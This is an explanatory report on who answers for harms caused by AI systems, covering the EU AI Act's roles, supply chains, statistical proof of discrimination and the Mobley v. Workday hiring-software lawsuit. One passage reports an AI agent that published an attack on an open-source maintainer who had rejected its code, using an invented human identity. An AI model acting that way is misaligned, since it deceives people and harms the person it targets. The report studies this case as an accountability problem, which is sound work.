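# Accountability for AI developers and human oversight of high-risk AI systems

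## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an AI system?

Accountability for an AI system concerns who must answer for what it does to people, to whom they must answer, and what can happen to them if their answer is inadequate. Suppose a woman applies for a job and is rejected within minutes because software ranked her application below a cut-off. One company built the software, another hosts it, and the employer chose the criteria and set the cut-off. If the software marked her down for her age or a disability, the builder can blame the employer's settings, the employer can blame the builder's model, and the host can blame both of them. Similar disputes have reached the courts, including Mobley v. Workday in the United States.

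The word "accountability" is vague. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens compared it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

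Bovens treats the possibility of consequences as essential, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. Consequences need not actually follow, so a regulator that investigates a hiring tool and finds nothing wrong has still held the employer to account. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition covers ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but often obtain redress. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An audit office, for example, may expose a failure and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

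Transparency alone is not accountability in Bovens's sense. An employer that publishes a detailed description of its screening software is transparent, but it is not accountable unless a particular body can question it and act on the answers. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, and public institutions usually already have a body that can do this. A private software company may have none until a legislature creates one.

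### Responsibility, liability and remedy

In ordinary speech, "responsible" has several related meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, distinguish four, which they take from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible.

One suggested test for causation comes from legal theory. It counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. Suppose hiring software gives an applicant 58 points and the employer has set the cut-off at 60. The score and the cut-off together produce the rejection, and neither would have done so alone, so the software's builder and the employer both count as causes. An investigator can use the test to identify whom to look at, but it does not rank the causes or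 settle who breached a duty or deserves blame.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate someone or bear a penalty for a harm. It can exist with no accounting at all, as when a company settles a claim and never explains what its software did. It can also exist without moral fault, since under strict liability a claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless. Accountability without liability is just as possible: an ombudsman may question an employer and publish a damning report where no court would award a penny. (Porter and colleagues themselves use "accountability" for being open to moral sanction, which shows how unsettled the vocabulary is.)

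The rejected applicant probably wants a remedy. The London policy institute Chatham House describes remedy in human rights law as reparation for the victim, accountability for those responsible, and measures to prevent a recurrence. A fine paid into the public treasury would hold the employer to account but give her no reparation. Chatham House also observes that AI governance principles commonly include a commitment to accountability, but that this often means impact assessments, audits or oversight, and that many sets of principles contain no provision for remedy.

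### The value chain and the search for a legal entity

The builder, the host and the employer are part of an AI value chain, the organisations that supply data, models, software, hosting and configuration for one system in use. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act), a 2024 law amended in July 2026, assigns duties to roles in this chain. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or brings it into use under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

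"Developer" is the everyday word for an organisation that builds a model or system, whatever its legal role. For example, an employer that commissions a screening tool from a contractor and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, even if the contractor wrote all the code. An employer that builds a tool for its own recruiters is both provider and deployer.

In the hiring case, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The hosting company's role is less clear. If it makes the system available to customers in the EU, it may be a distributor, another of the Act's roles, but a firm that only rents out computing power does not obviously fit any of them. The Act applies to such firms less directly. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the July amendments, requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that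 supplies models, tools, services or components for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Those who publish free and open-source tools are exempt, unless what they publish is a general-purpose AI model.

The applicant is an affected person, meaning that an AI system produces a decision, score or recommendation about her. The Act applies to affected persons in the EU, but she has no contract with the software company or the host and may never learn their names.

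The software itself has none of these duties. Unlike companies and public bodies, AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, as Porter and colleagues point out, so they can have tasks but no legal obligations, and nobody can sue or fine them. Porter and colleagues think AI systems also lack moral responsibility, because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do; other philosophers appeal to their lack of consciousness or understanding. Holding a ranking program liable would also be impractical, because it owns nothing with which to pay damages.

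It can be hard to hold the engineers who trained the model or the recruiter who set the cut-off to account, because outsiders can seldom work out who inside a large organisation contributed what. Bovens discusses this as the problem of many hands. A forum can respond by holding to account the organisation itself, its most senior official, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Bovens finds the individual approach morally the most adequate. Courts and regulators nevertheless often hold the organisation accountable, because they then need not establish which employee met which conditions for responsibility.

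That approach is weaker when the organisation is part of the state. When Bovens wrote, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal law, and only Norway, Denmark and Ireland accepted that both central and local government could be criminally liable. A benefits agency that misused an AI system might have to answer to an administrative court or an ombudsman but still be immune from prosecution.

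### Rights violations and who must prevent them

If the software marked the applicant down for her age, she suffered a rights violation rather than physical injury or property damage. A rights violation is a breach of a protected entitlement such as equal treatment, a fair procedure, privacy or liberty. Chatham House collects several examples. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal found that a credit institution had discriminated against someone by refusing credit based on statistics about other people, using criteria such as gender, first language, age and residential area. In 2017 a US district court let Houston teachers pursue a claim against their school district's use of an algorithm to decide whom to dismiss, because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider a computed risk of reoffending at sentencing,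 so long as it does not determine the sentence.

These harms differ from physical injuries. Someone with a broken arm knows about it, and a doctor can confirm it. A rejected applicant sees only the decision in her own case, and discrimination may become visible only when somebody compares many decisions. A procedure can also be unfair even if the result was right. The Houston teachers' claim, for example, did not depend on showing that the scores were wrong. In Britain, a man objected to police cameras that captured his face for a moment and compared it with a watch list. The system deleted images immediately if it found no match, but the Court of Appeal held in 2020 that the police had no proper legal basis for using it.

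The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" separates death or serious harm to health from the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Chatham House notes that systems built on individual complaints handle large harms to a few people better than harms to many, and an AI system can treat thousands of applicants unfairly in the same small way. Chatham House therefore recommends that groups be able to complain about a whole AI system as well as about single decisions.

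Human rights treaties primarily bind states. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) also describe states as the primary duty-bearers, and have three parts, "protect, respect and remedy". States must protect people against abuse by businesses, including by taking appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress it. A state is not automatically responsible for what a private company does, but it may breach its own obligations if it fails to take those steps. Companies should respect human rights, and people whose rights a business has harmed should have access to a remedy.

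Under the corporate part of the Principles, a company should avoid causing or contributing to harm. It should also try to prevent harm that is directly linked to its products through a business relationship, even if it did not contribute to that harm. By this standard, a software company could not ignore a customer that configured its tool to screen out older applicants. It should use whatever leverage it has over the customer, and consider ending the relationship if it has none and cannot gain any.

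The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Principles in June 2011, but they create no new obligations in international law. Their commentary distinguishes the responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability, which it leaves largely to national law. In Bovens's terms, the Principles describe what a company should explain but provide no forum that can impose consequences on it. Companies' binding duties come mainly from statutes, such as those on discrimination, employment and privacy, and now the AI Act.

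### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk AI systems, which it defines more by use than by technology. Most of the uses that threaten rights appear in Annex III, which lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended text. The list includes software for filtering job applications and systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for benefits or to decide whether to reclaim them.

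An AI system can also be classed as high-risk through the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. It must be a safety component of a product covered by those laws, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a third-party safety assessment. The European Commission gives the examples of a system that controls when lift doors close, which could injure someone if it failed, and one that predicts a dangerous rise in pressure in industrial equipment and triggers a shutdown. A music recommender in a connected toy is not a safety component. The July 2026 amendment confirmed that systems used only for things like convenience or efficiency do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

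Article 6(3) then takes some Annex III systems back out. The exemption is for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence a decision, and it has four possible grounds:

- the system performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a human properly reviews the result;
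- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The European Commission's examples of exempt systems include a tool that checks an applicant's bar membership against the official register and one that schedules interviews. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk, even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. The law firm Hogan Lovells also concludes from the guidelines that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category merely by putting a human in charge. A provider also cannot use the exemption for a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate them.

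These examples come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which appeared in May, more than three months after the deadline in the Act. In practice, the provider first decides whether its system is high-risk. A company that considers its system exempt must document its reasoning, register the system, and show authorities the assessment on request, but it does not need their prior approval. The duties start only on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*.

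There is even less agreement beyond the EU. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The question of who is legally responsible when AI causes harm "took centre stage" on the second day, as Johnson reported in *When AI hurts people, who’s to blame?* for the UN's news service, but none of the co-chairs' points of convergence settles it. Those points, which appear in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, concern AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, the protection of human rights and the need for cooperation.

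Venturini and Meira (2026), from the organisation Derechos Digitales, argue in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* that part of the problem is companies that have no legal presence in countries where their systems do harm. They add that the same system can face rigorous scrutiny in one country and almost none in another. They want a permanent international mechanism for documenting harms, and stronger UN human rights bodies to take up the evidence. That could give people outside the EU somewhere to bring their evidence, but the bodies they name mostly investigate and recommend. A rejected job applicant would still need a national court or regulator to order compensation.

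## Why is it hard to trace a rights violation to one company?

Before a court or regulator can order a company to compensate a rejected applicant, somebody generally has to show what the company did and how that contributed to the rejection. Under the test of causation that Porter and colleagues use, both the software's builder and the employer count as causes. The applicant still has to decide whom to sue, and each company she picks can argue that another one mattered more.

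### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) described the problem of many hands in government. Many officials contribute to a policy in different ways, so it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The usual answers are to blame whoever is in charge or the whole organisation, but Thompson thought that both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted freely and knowingly.

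In a company that makes hiring software, one employee might choose past hiring decisions as training data, another might pick the model, a third might test its accuracy, and a manager might approve the release. If past recruiters favoured young people, the model can learn to do the same even though nobody wanted it to. Each employee has an excuse. For example, the tester was not told to compare age groups, and the manager relied on the tester. Thompson observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that the people who know about a defect may not be the people who have the power to fix it.

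Thompson's partial solution is to describe the failure more narrowly. It may be impossible to find one person who caused all the damage from an oil spill, but possible to find out who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, replacing "the software discriminated" with "nobody compared the pass rates of older and younger applicants before release" points to whoever was in charge of testing. This works less well when the harm is far greater than any one person's mistake. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint specific people to watch for structural defects, so that it is clear whom to blame if they fail to.

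In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers:

- **many hands**, because teams and companies build software together, often from other people's components;
- **bugs**, because developers treat errors as a natural hazard of software for which nobody is at fault;
- **blaming the computer**, because once people have blamed the machine they tend to look no further;
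- **ownership without liability**, because software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming responsibility for what the products do.

In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues argue that machine learning has raised these barriers. Bugs are one example. If a programmer's typing error causes a wrong result, someone can find the error and ask why nobody caught it earlier. But a system that learns from data makes some errors even when everything works as intended. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate. Its developers can describe any particular missed cancer as one of the expected 6%.

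People decided that 94% accuracy was good enough, which weakens that excuse. The average can also hide higher error rates for some patients. If nine in ten patients have light skin and the detector is right about 96% of them, it could be right about only 76% of the others and still be 94% accurate overall.

Cooper and colleagues describe a similar evasion that relies on chance. Developers usually shuffle the training examples, and merely changing their order can noticeably alter how well a tumour detector performs. It is then tempting to put a missed tumour down to randomness, although somebody chose which version of the model to use. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting: it played a part in the harm, but it intended nothing. (Whether a system's independence can ever leave a "responsibility gap", with no human responsible at all, is a separate dispute.)

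Harms outside AI can also have many contributors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that a single error is seldom the whole cause of a computer-related disaster such as a plane crash, so investigations usually lead in many directions. If the contributors all work for one company, a legal claim may still succeed, because a court can often hold the company itself accountable. The problem is more serious when they work for different companies.

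### Supply chains

Many companies now rent the AI components of their products instead of building them or buying them outright. In the arrangement that Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) describe in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, a customer's application sends data over the internet to an AI company, whose model processes it on servers the AI company owns or manages and returns the result. The AI company keeps control of the model even while someone else's product is using it. The customer may then sell its own product to others, as with exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition for universities.

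This arrangement splits both control and knowledge. The AI company knows how it trained and tested the model but may not know that a customer is using it to screen job applicants, while the customer, who knows about the applicants, cannot inspect the model. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly and perhaps the firms they deal with, but little beyond that. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the "accountability horizon". The chain of companies can also change from one use to the next. For instance, if a video service detects a face, it might call on a second company's service to identify the person, and then on a third to raise an alarm.

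Cobbe and colleagues argue that often no company in the supply chain knows enough about both the model and its use to assess the risks reliably. They therefore doubt that risk management is a sound basis for regulation, including in the EU's AI Act, which was still a proposal when they wrote. The final Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with most of their suppliers, which should help providers learn more about what their direct suppliers contribute.

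*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) examines this problem in recruitment, where employers can choose from more than 250 commercial AI tools. The paper argues that a program that reads CVs, an algorithm that ranks them and an employer's cut-off can each seem fair alone yet discriminate in combination.

Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline in US employment law, a selection rate for one group below 80% of the rate for the most successful group is a sign of discrimination. Suppose one vendor's software reads applications and another's ranks them, and each passes older applicants at 85% of the rate for younger ones. Each vendor meets the guideline, but applicants have to pass both stages, so the whole process selects older applicants at only about 72% of the rate for younger ones (0.85 × 0.85) and fails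 it. Neither vendor's own test results would reveal this, and neither component broke the guideline by itself.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about AI supply chains generally. A risk may come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and appear only once the system is in use, so it makes little sense to hold one of them responsible for the whole outcome. The paper proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is fair in principle, but the information needed to do so is missing.

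Finding the cause might not end the discrimination either. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the employer usually has the legal duty to fix the problem but cannot alter the vendor's model, while the vendor cannot change the employer's settings.

The applicant may not be able to find out from public sources which companies were involved. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt at a public map. It started with 36 major model developers and used automated searches to collect over 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then extracted the relationships described in them, such as who supplies models or computing power to whom. The map covers about 9,700 organisations, but the documents leave out private deals, and coverage is best around the large developers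 where the search began. A small recruitment vendor may be missing. Even a complete map of business relationships would not show which companies' systems processed her application.

Often, fewer companies could be responsible than these numbers suggest. Cobbe and colleagues stress that some companies in a chain provide only supporting services that have no meaningful effect on the outcome. In the hiring case, that probably rules out the company that rents out the servers, leaving the software's builder, the employer, and perhaps the supplier of the underlying model.

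### Opacity

A legal system that relies on victims to complain will miss people who do not know that an algorithm harmed them. *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations*, an article on human rights law, cites the disability rights activist Mia Ahlgren, who asked how a disabled applicant rejected in the first round would ever find out that an algorithm was responsible and that the rejection had to do with the disability. The article argues that human rights law is poorly suited to AI harms because of how noticeable they are, when they occur and how they are caused.

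Disclosure rules do not always help. New York City requires employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools, but Sharma and Molamohammadi cite research in which only 5% of employers had done so. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

The maker of a system may also be unable to explain its output. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and an investigator can look for one that deducts points for age. A machine-learning model contains a very large number of numerical settings, which are adjusted during training until the model's outputs fit past examples. No single setting represents a rule about age. Removing age from the data may not help, because the model can predict it from other information, such as a graduation date. The maker can tell the applicant her score and what information went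 into it, but may be unable to explain accurately why she scored 58 and not 62.

This technical opacity is less of an obstacle to proving discrimination than people often assume. An investigator with access to the tool can submit pairs of applications that differ only in graduation date and compare the scores, without understanding how the model works. Access is harder to get, because Cooper and colleagues report that companies refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems, saying the systems contain trade secrets. Companies choose this kind of secrecy, and a legislature or court can overrule them.

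Sometimes the victim knows that an AI system was involved but not whose it was. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines a case involving OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human approval. An agent published an attack on the maintainer of an open-source project who had rejected its proposed code. It used an invented human identity, and Nguyen and colleagues could not identify the person who ran it. OpenClaw's developers were easy to find, but finding them did not reveal who had set up this agent or what that person had told it to do.

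### Contracts and corporate form

Even if the applicant identifies the companies, they have probably already agreed, in contracts she has never seen, who will pay if something goes wrong.

In the 1990s, software companies used licences to deny responsibility even for harm caused directly by defects in their programs. Cobbe and colleagues find that AI companies now do something similar through service agreements, which they typically offer to smaller customers on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. In these agreements, the companies disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use the service but keep the right to change or withdraw it.

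Contracts may also describe the parties' roles in a way that suits the AI company. EU data protection law places the main duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and lighter ones on a "processor" that follows its instructions. AI companies tend to call themselves processors, even when they use customers' data to improve their own services. The EU's Court of Justice looks at the facts rather than the label, as Cobbe and colleagues note, but someone first has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

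A disclaimer between the vendor and the employer does not normally take away the applicant's legal rights, because she never agreed to it. But if she wins against the employer, the disclaimer may stop the employer from recovering the money from the vendor. The employer may also have agreed to indemnify the vendor, which means covering the vendor's losses. The vendor can then lose in court and have the employer pay, so it has less reason to make its tool fair.

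A corporate group can also divide its work among subsidiaries, keeping the model in one, employing the engineers in a second and signing customer contracts through a third. Each is a separate legal entity, and courts do not generally make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts just because it owns the subsidiary. The applicant may win against the subsidiary that sold the tool and then find that it has few assets. If the vendor is insolvent, she has to claim alongside its other creditors, and the staff and records that might have explained her score may be gone.

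If the vendor is abroad, a person whose rights were violated needs a court that will hear the case and a way to enforce the judgment in the vendor's country. Some companies spread their work across borders partly for legal reasons. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of outsourcing the cleaning and labelling of training data to countries with weaker privacy or labour laws.

Having several possible defendants can make it harder to hold any of them liable. Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), in *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, use "liability gap" for any result in which legal liability does not match moral responsibility. The law may make nobody liable, or it may hold the wrong person liable, such as the employee who happened to be operating the system. A gap can also arise when several companies are potentially liable and all escape by blaming each other, or when several areas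 of law apply and each company relies on whichever favours it. A company may also genuinely not know who was at fault, because it may not know who made all the components it bought.

Custers and colleagues suggest that the law could presume that everyone involved is liable unless they prove that they owed no duty of care. The applicant would then not have to work out who in the supply chain was responsible. They concede that this might discourage innovation. It also would not help an applicant when the defendant cannot pay.

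### Harms that show only in groups

The remaining obstacle would exist even if one solvent company had built and used the whole system. Suppose a screening tool passes 60% of applicants under 40 and 45% of equally qualified applicants over 40. The ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which is below four-fifths. (US agencies wrote that guideline for race, sex and ethnicity rather than age, but it is a convenient yardstick here.)

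| Per 100 applicants | Pass | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Over 40 | 45 | 55 |
| Over 40, if treated like the young | 60 | 40 |

The tool rejects 55 older applicants, 15 more than it would at the younger group's rate. If everyone over 40 who passed would also have passed under equal treatment, then 15 of the 55 were rejected because of the disparity, and the other 40 would have been rejected anyway. If nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that a given rejected applicant is among the 15 is 15/55, or about 27%.

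In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant's wrongdoing more likely than not caused her loss, which means a probability above 50%. If the wrongdoing caused losses to 15 of 55 claimants but no one can tell which 15, each claimant can show a probability of only about 27%, so all 55 claims fail.

For any rejected older applicant to have a more than 50% chance that the disparity caused their rejection, the tool would have to reject older applicants more than twice as often as younger ones. It rejects 40% of younger applicants, so it would have to reject more than 80% of older ones, leaving fewer than 20% to pass. Under the four-fifths guideline, a pass rate below 48% for older applicants is enough to indicate a disparity. At any pass rate from 20% up to 48%, the evidence clearly shows a disparity but can't prove an individual case. Some US courts have used the same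 doubling threshold in claims about drugs and chemicals, where a study may show that a substance causes a disease without showing that it caused a particular patient's illness.

The 27% figure depends on the assumptions. If the tool also passed five older applicants who would have failed under equal treatment, then 20 others must have failed because of unequal treatment to produce the net difference of 15, and the chance rises to 36%. But if the employer can interview only a fixed number of people and the two groups are equally large, 52.5% of each group would pass under equal treatment. Then only 7.5 in every hundred older applicants lose their place because of the disparity, and the chance falls to about 14%.

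Discrimination law can accept statistical proof because a claim can challenge an employer's practice rather than its treatment of a particular person. In US law, as Sharma and Molamohammadi explain, if selection rates differ enough between groups, the employer must show that its procedure is job-related and necessary for the business. EU law similarly prohibits an apparently neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can justify it. The statistics are direct evidence of the practice's effect on the group, so a court can order the employer to stop using the tool without knowing which 15 people it harmed.

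Ordinary injury law compensates a particular person for a particular loss, so a court has to determine what would have happened to that person otherwise. If courts lowered the threshold and compensated all 55 rejected applicants in full, the employer would pay for 40 rejections that the disparity did not cause. Paying each applicant 27% of a full award would make the employer's total bill right, but 15 people would get too little and 40 would get money they were not owed. Discrimination cases raise the same problem when a court has condemned a practice and must then compensate individuals. Courts can address it by requiring the employer to prove that a particular applicant would have failed anyway.

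Statistical proof of discrimination requires enough applicants. If 100 people from each of two groups apply, and 60 pass from one and 45 from the other, the difference is just large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it. With 20 in each group, the same rates give 12 and 9 passes, which could easily be luck. A small employer may therefore never detect the disparity. A vendor with thousands of applicants across many employers could, but Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors may lack reliable data on applicants' demographic characteristics.

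### Would better records solve the problem?

One objection is that tracing is hard mainly because companies choose not to keep or share records. Cooper and colleagues come close to this view. They describe tracing harm through models built from other people's models as "an addressable technical challenge, not an insurmountable epistemological barrier", and attribute the barriers to how the industry makes and sells software rather than to software itself. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that vendors may not retain old versions of their models and employers may not log their settings. Recording the software version, score and cut-off for each application would be cheap, but applicants could use those records as evidence in court, which gives companies a reason not to keep them.

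Nguyen and colleagues disagree. After reviewing 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, they argue that some combinations of people, systems and institutions make accountability unachievable "regardless of effort". They listed 20 conditions that contribute to this and found 17 of them in OpenClaw. Their claim is less pessimistic than it sounds because it covers only effort within an existing arrangement. A law could change that arrangement, for example by requiring everyone who runs an agent to register it. They also think that some organisations benefit from unaccountability and help to maintain it, which is consistent with the objection.

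Sharma and Molamohammadi make a stronger counter-argument, that no single company could see enough of a combined hiring system to audit it, even if all the companies involved cooperated. This is a good reason not to rely on any one company's audit, but an outside auditor with every company's records and access to the working system might still succeed. Sharma and Molamohammadi also recommend auditing the whole system.

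The objection applies most to opacity, since companies decide whether to tell applicants about a tool and whether to give auditors access, although no record will make a model's reasoning simple. It also largely applies to supply chains, where shared logs could show which systems handled an application. It partly applies to the problem of many hands, because Thompson's narrower questions can be answered with a record of who approved what. It hardly applies to corporate form, because an insolvent vendor can hand over every document it has and still be unable to pay.

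When a harm falls on a group, nobody can calculate the 0.75 without records of who passed and who failed. With a saved copy of the model, an expert could also rescore the applicant's file without the signs of her age, which might replace the 27% chance with a nearly definite answer about whether she would have passed. But the expert would have to decide what counts as a sign of age. A graduation date clearly does, but thirty years of experience is also a qualification, so two honest experts could treat it differently and reach different answers.

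## What happened when people tried to trace real violations?

An expert can rescore a rejected application only after someone hands over the file and a copy of the model. In Mobley v. Workday, the American lawsuit over hiring software, the two sides have spent much of their time disputing evidence. The obstacles were different in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and in Michigan's MiDAS affair, where government agencies wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.

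### Mobley v. Workday: can applicants sue the vendor?

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use Workday's recruitment software, and that all of them turned him down. One was Hewlett Packard, where he was already doing very similar work as a contractor. Another employer's rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but none of the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

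Workday denies that its tools discriminate. It told Fortune (2025) that they "do not make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control of hiring. On that view, Mobley should have sued the employers, but there were dozens of them, and each could have replied that it had relied on Workday's scores.

US federal laws on employment discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin agreed that Mobley had not shown Workday to be an employment agency, because he did not allege facts suggesting that it finds candidates for employers. But these laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a company can be an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally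 perform themselves, such as rejecting candidates, whether the company uses a person or a program to do it.

Lin worried that nobody might be liable if applicants could not sue the vendor. At the hearing, she had asked about a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would fail if they did not know about the design.

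The ruling does not cover every software company. Suppose an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40. Lin wrote that the maker of the spreadsheet program would not be the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly do, by rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

This distinction is less clear between the extremes. An employer that asks for "digital natives" has chosen a criterion that disadvantages older applicants, but the vendor's model may determine which CVs fit the description. Both then contribute to the result, and a court would have to decide whether the software merely carried out the employer's wishes.

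Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally because, under the case law she applied, a company's knowledge that its tool disadvantages a group is not enough to show intent. Mobley could continue with disparate impact claims, which challenge a practice's effect on a group and require no proof of intent. Lin also dismissed a claim that Workday had aided and abetted its customers' discrimination. Mobley had not alleged that any particular employer discriminated or that Workday knew of it, and an applicant who sees only rejection emails can hardly know either.

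At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible. Lin reasoned that the common factor among the employers was Workday, and compared Mobley's experience to a single employer rejecting more than a hundred qualified applicants like him. Mobley's rejections are weaker evidence than that, because those applicants would all have different CVs, while any flaw in his own could count against him every time. His rejections were enough for the case to proceed, but he would need much better evidence to win.

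In May 2025 the case grew from one applicant to potentially millions. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other people can choose to join. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Lin replied that widespread discrimination, if it had happened, was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case. The decision was preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the legal test as a "low bar".

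The collective is open to people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend. The AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, and then either given the employer an unfavourable result or rejected the applicant automatically. Lin excluded people screened only on criteria the employer had selected, since Workday would then be no different from the spreadsheet maker.

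Workday objected that it did not recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. Lin pointed out that Workday's website advertised "job recommendations". One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, also compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and rates the match as strong, good, fair or low. Lin did not decide whether a "fair" score counts as a refusal to recommend, and told the two sides to discuss where to draw the line.

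Members who only want the court to stop the practice don't have to show that they would have got the job, because Lin treated having to compete on unequal terms as the injury. Members who want compensation may have to show more.

In June 2026 Lin let the applicants pursue claims under California's anti-discrimination law, including those who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. She reasoned that Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people by relying on signs of illness such as gaps in employment.

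The judge held that Workday's liability as an agent under the state law does not depend on its customers' liability, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of the law firm Duane Morris. The ruling could make tracing easier, because an applicant could pursue the vendor for its own conduct without first proving a case against each employer.

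Workday cited two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country for the view that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal this point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If a higher court later sides with Workday, the age collective could fail even if the tools do disadvantage older people.

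### Mobley v. Workday: who has the evidence?

To prove a disparity, the plaintiffs need to know who applied, how the software scored them, what happened to them, which groups they belong to, and which employers had switched on which features. In July 2025 Lin ordered Workday to list the customers using AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Livermore Vine (2025) reported that Workday had objected because it introduced those features after Mobley sued.

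The applicants' lawyers received a customer list on 7 October 2025, but three months later they had not subpoenaed any other company. Judge Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". They had apparently not even downloaded some of the documents Workday had sent them. Some of the delay therefore comes from how the lawyers ran the case, not from the difficulty of tracing AI harms.

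The lawyers then tried to get the employers' applicant data from Workday, which stores it. On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to order Workday to produce it. Under US procedure, a company must produce only what it possesses or controls, and Workday's contracts say that each customer owns its own data. The contracts let Workday disclose the data under a court order, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday control, because it had no legal right to obtain the data on demand (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

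The result is somewhat circular, because Workday may release the data if a court orders it to, but the court will not do so because Workday otherwise has no right to the data. A year earlier, Lin had thought the same clause would probably let Workday look up enough information to notify members of the collective.

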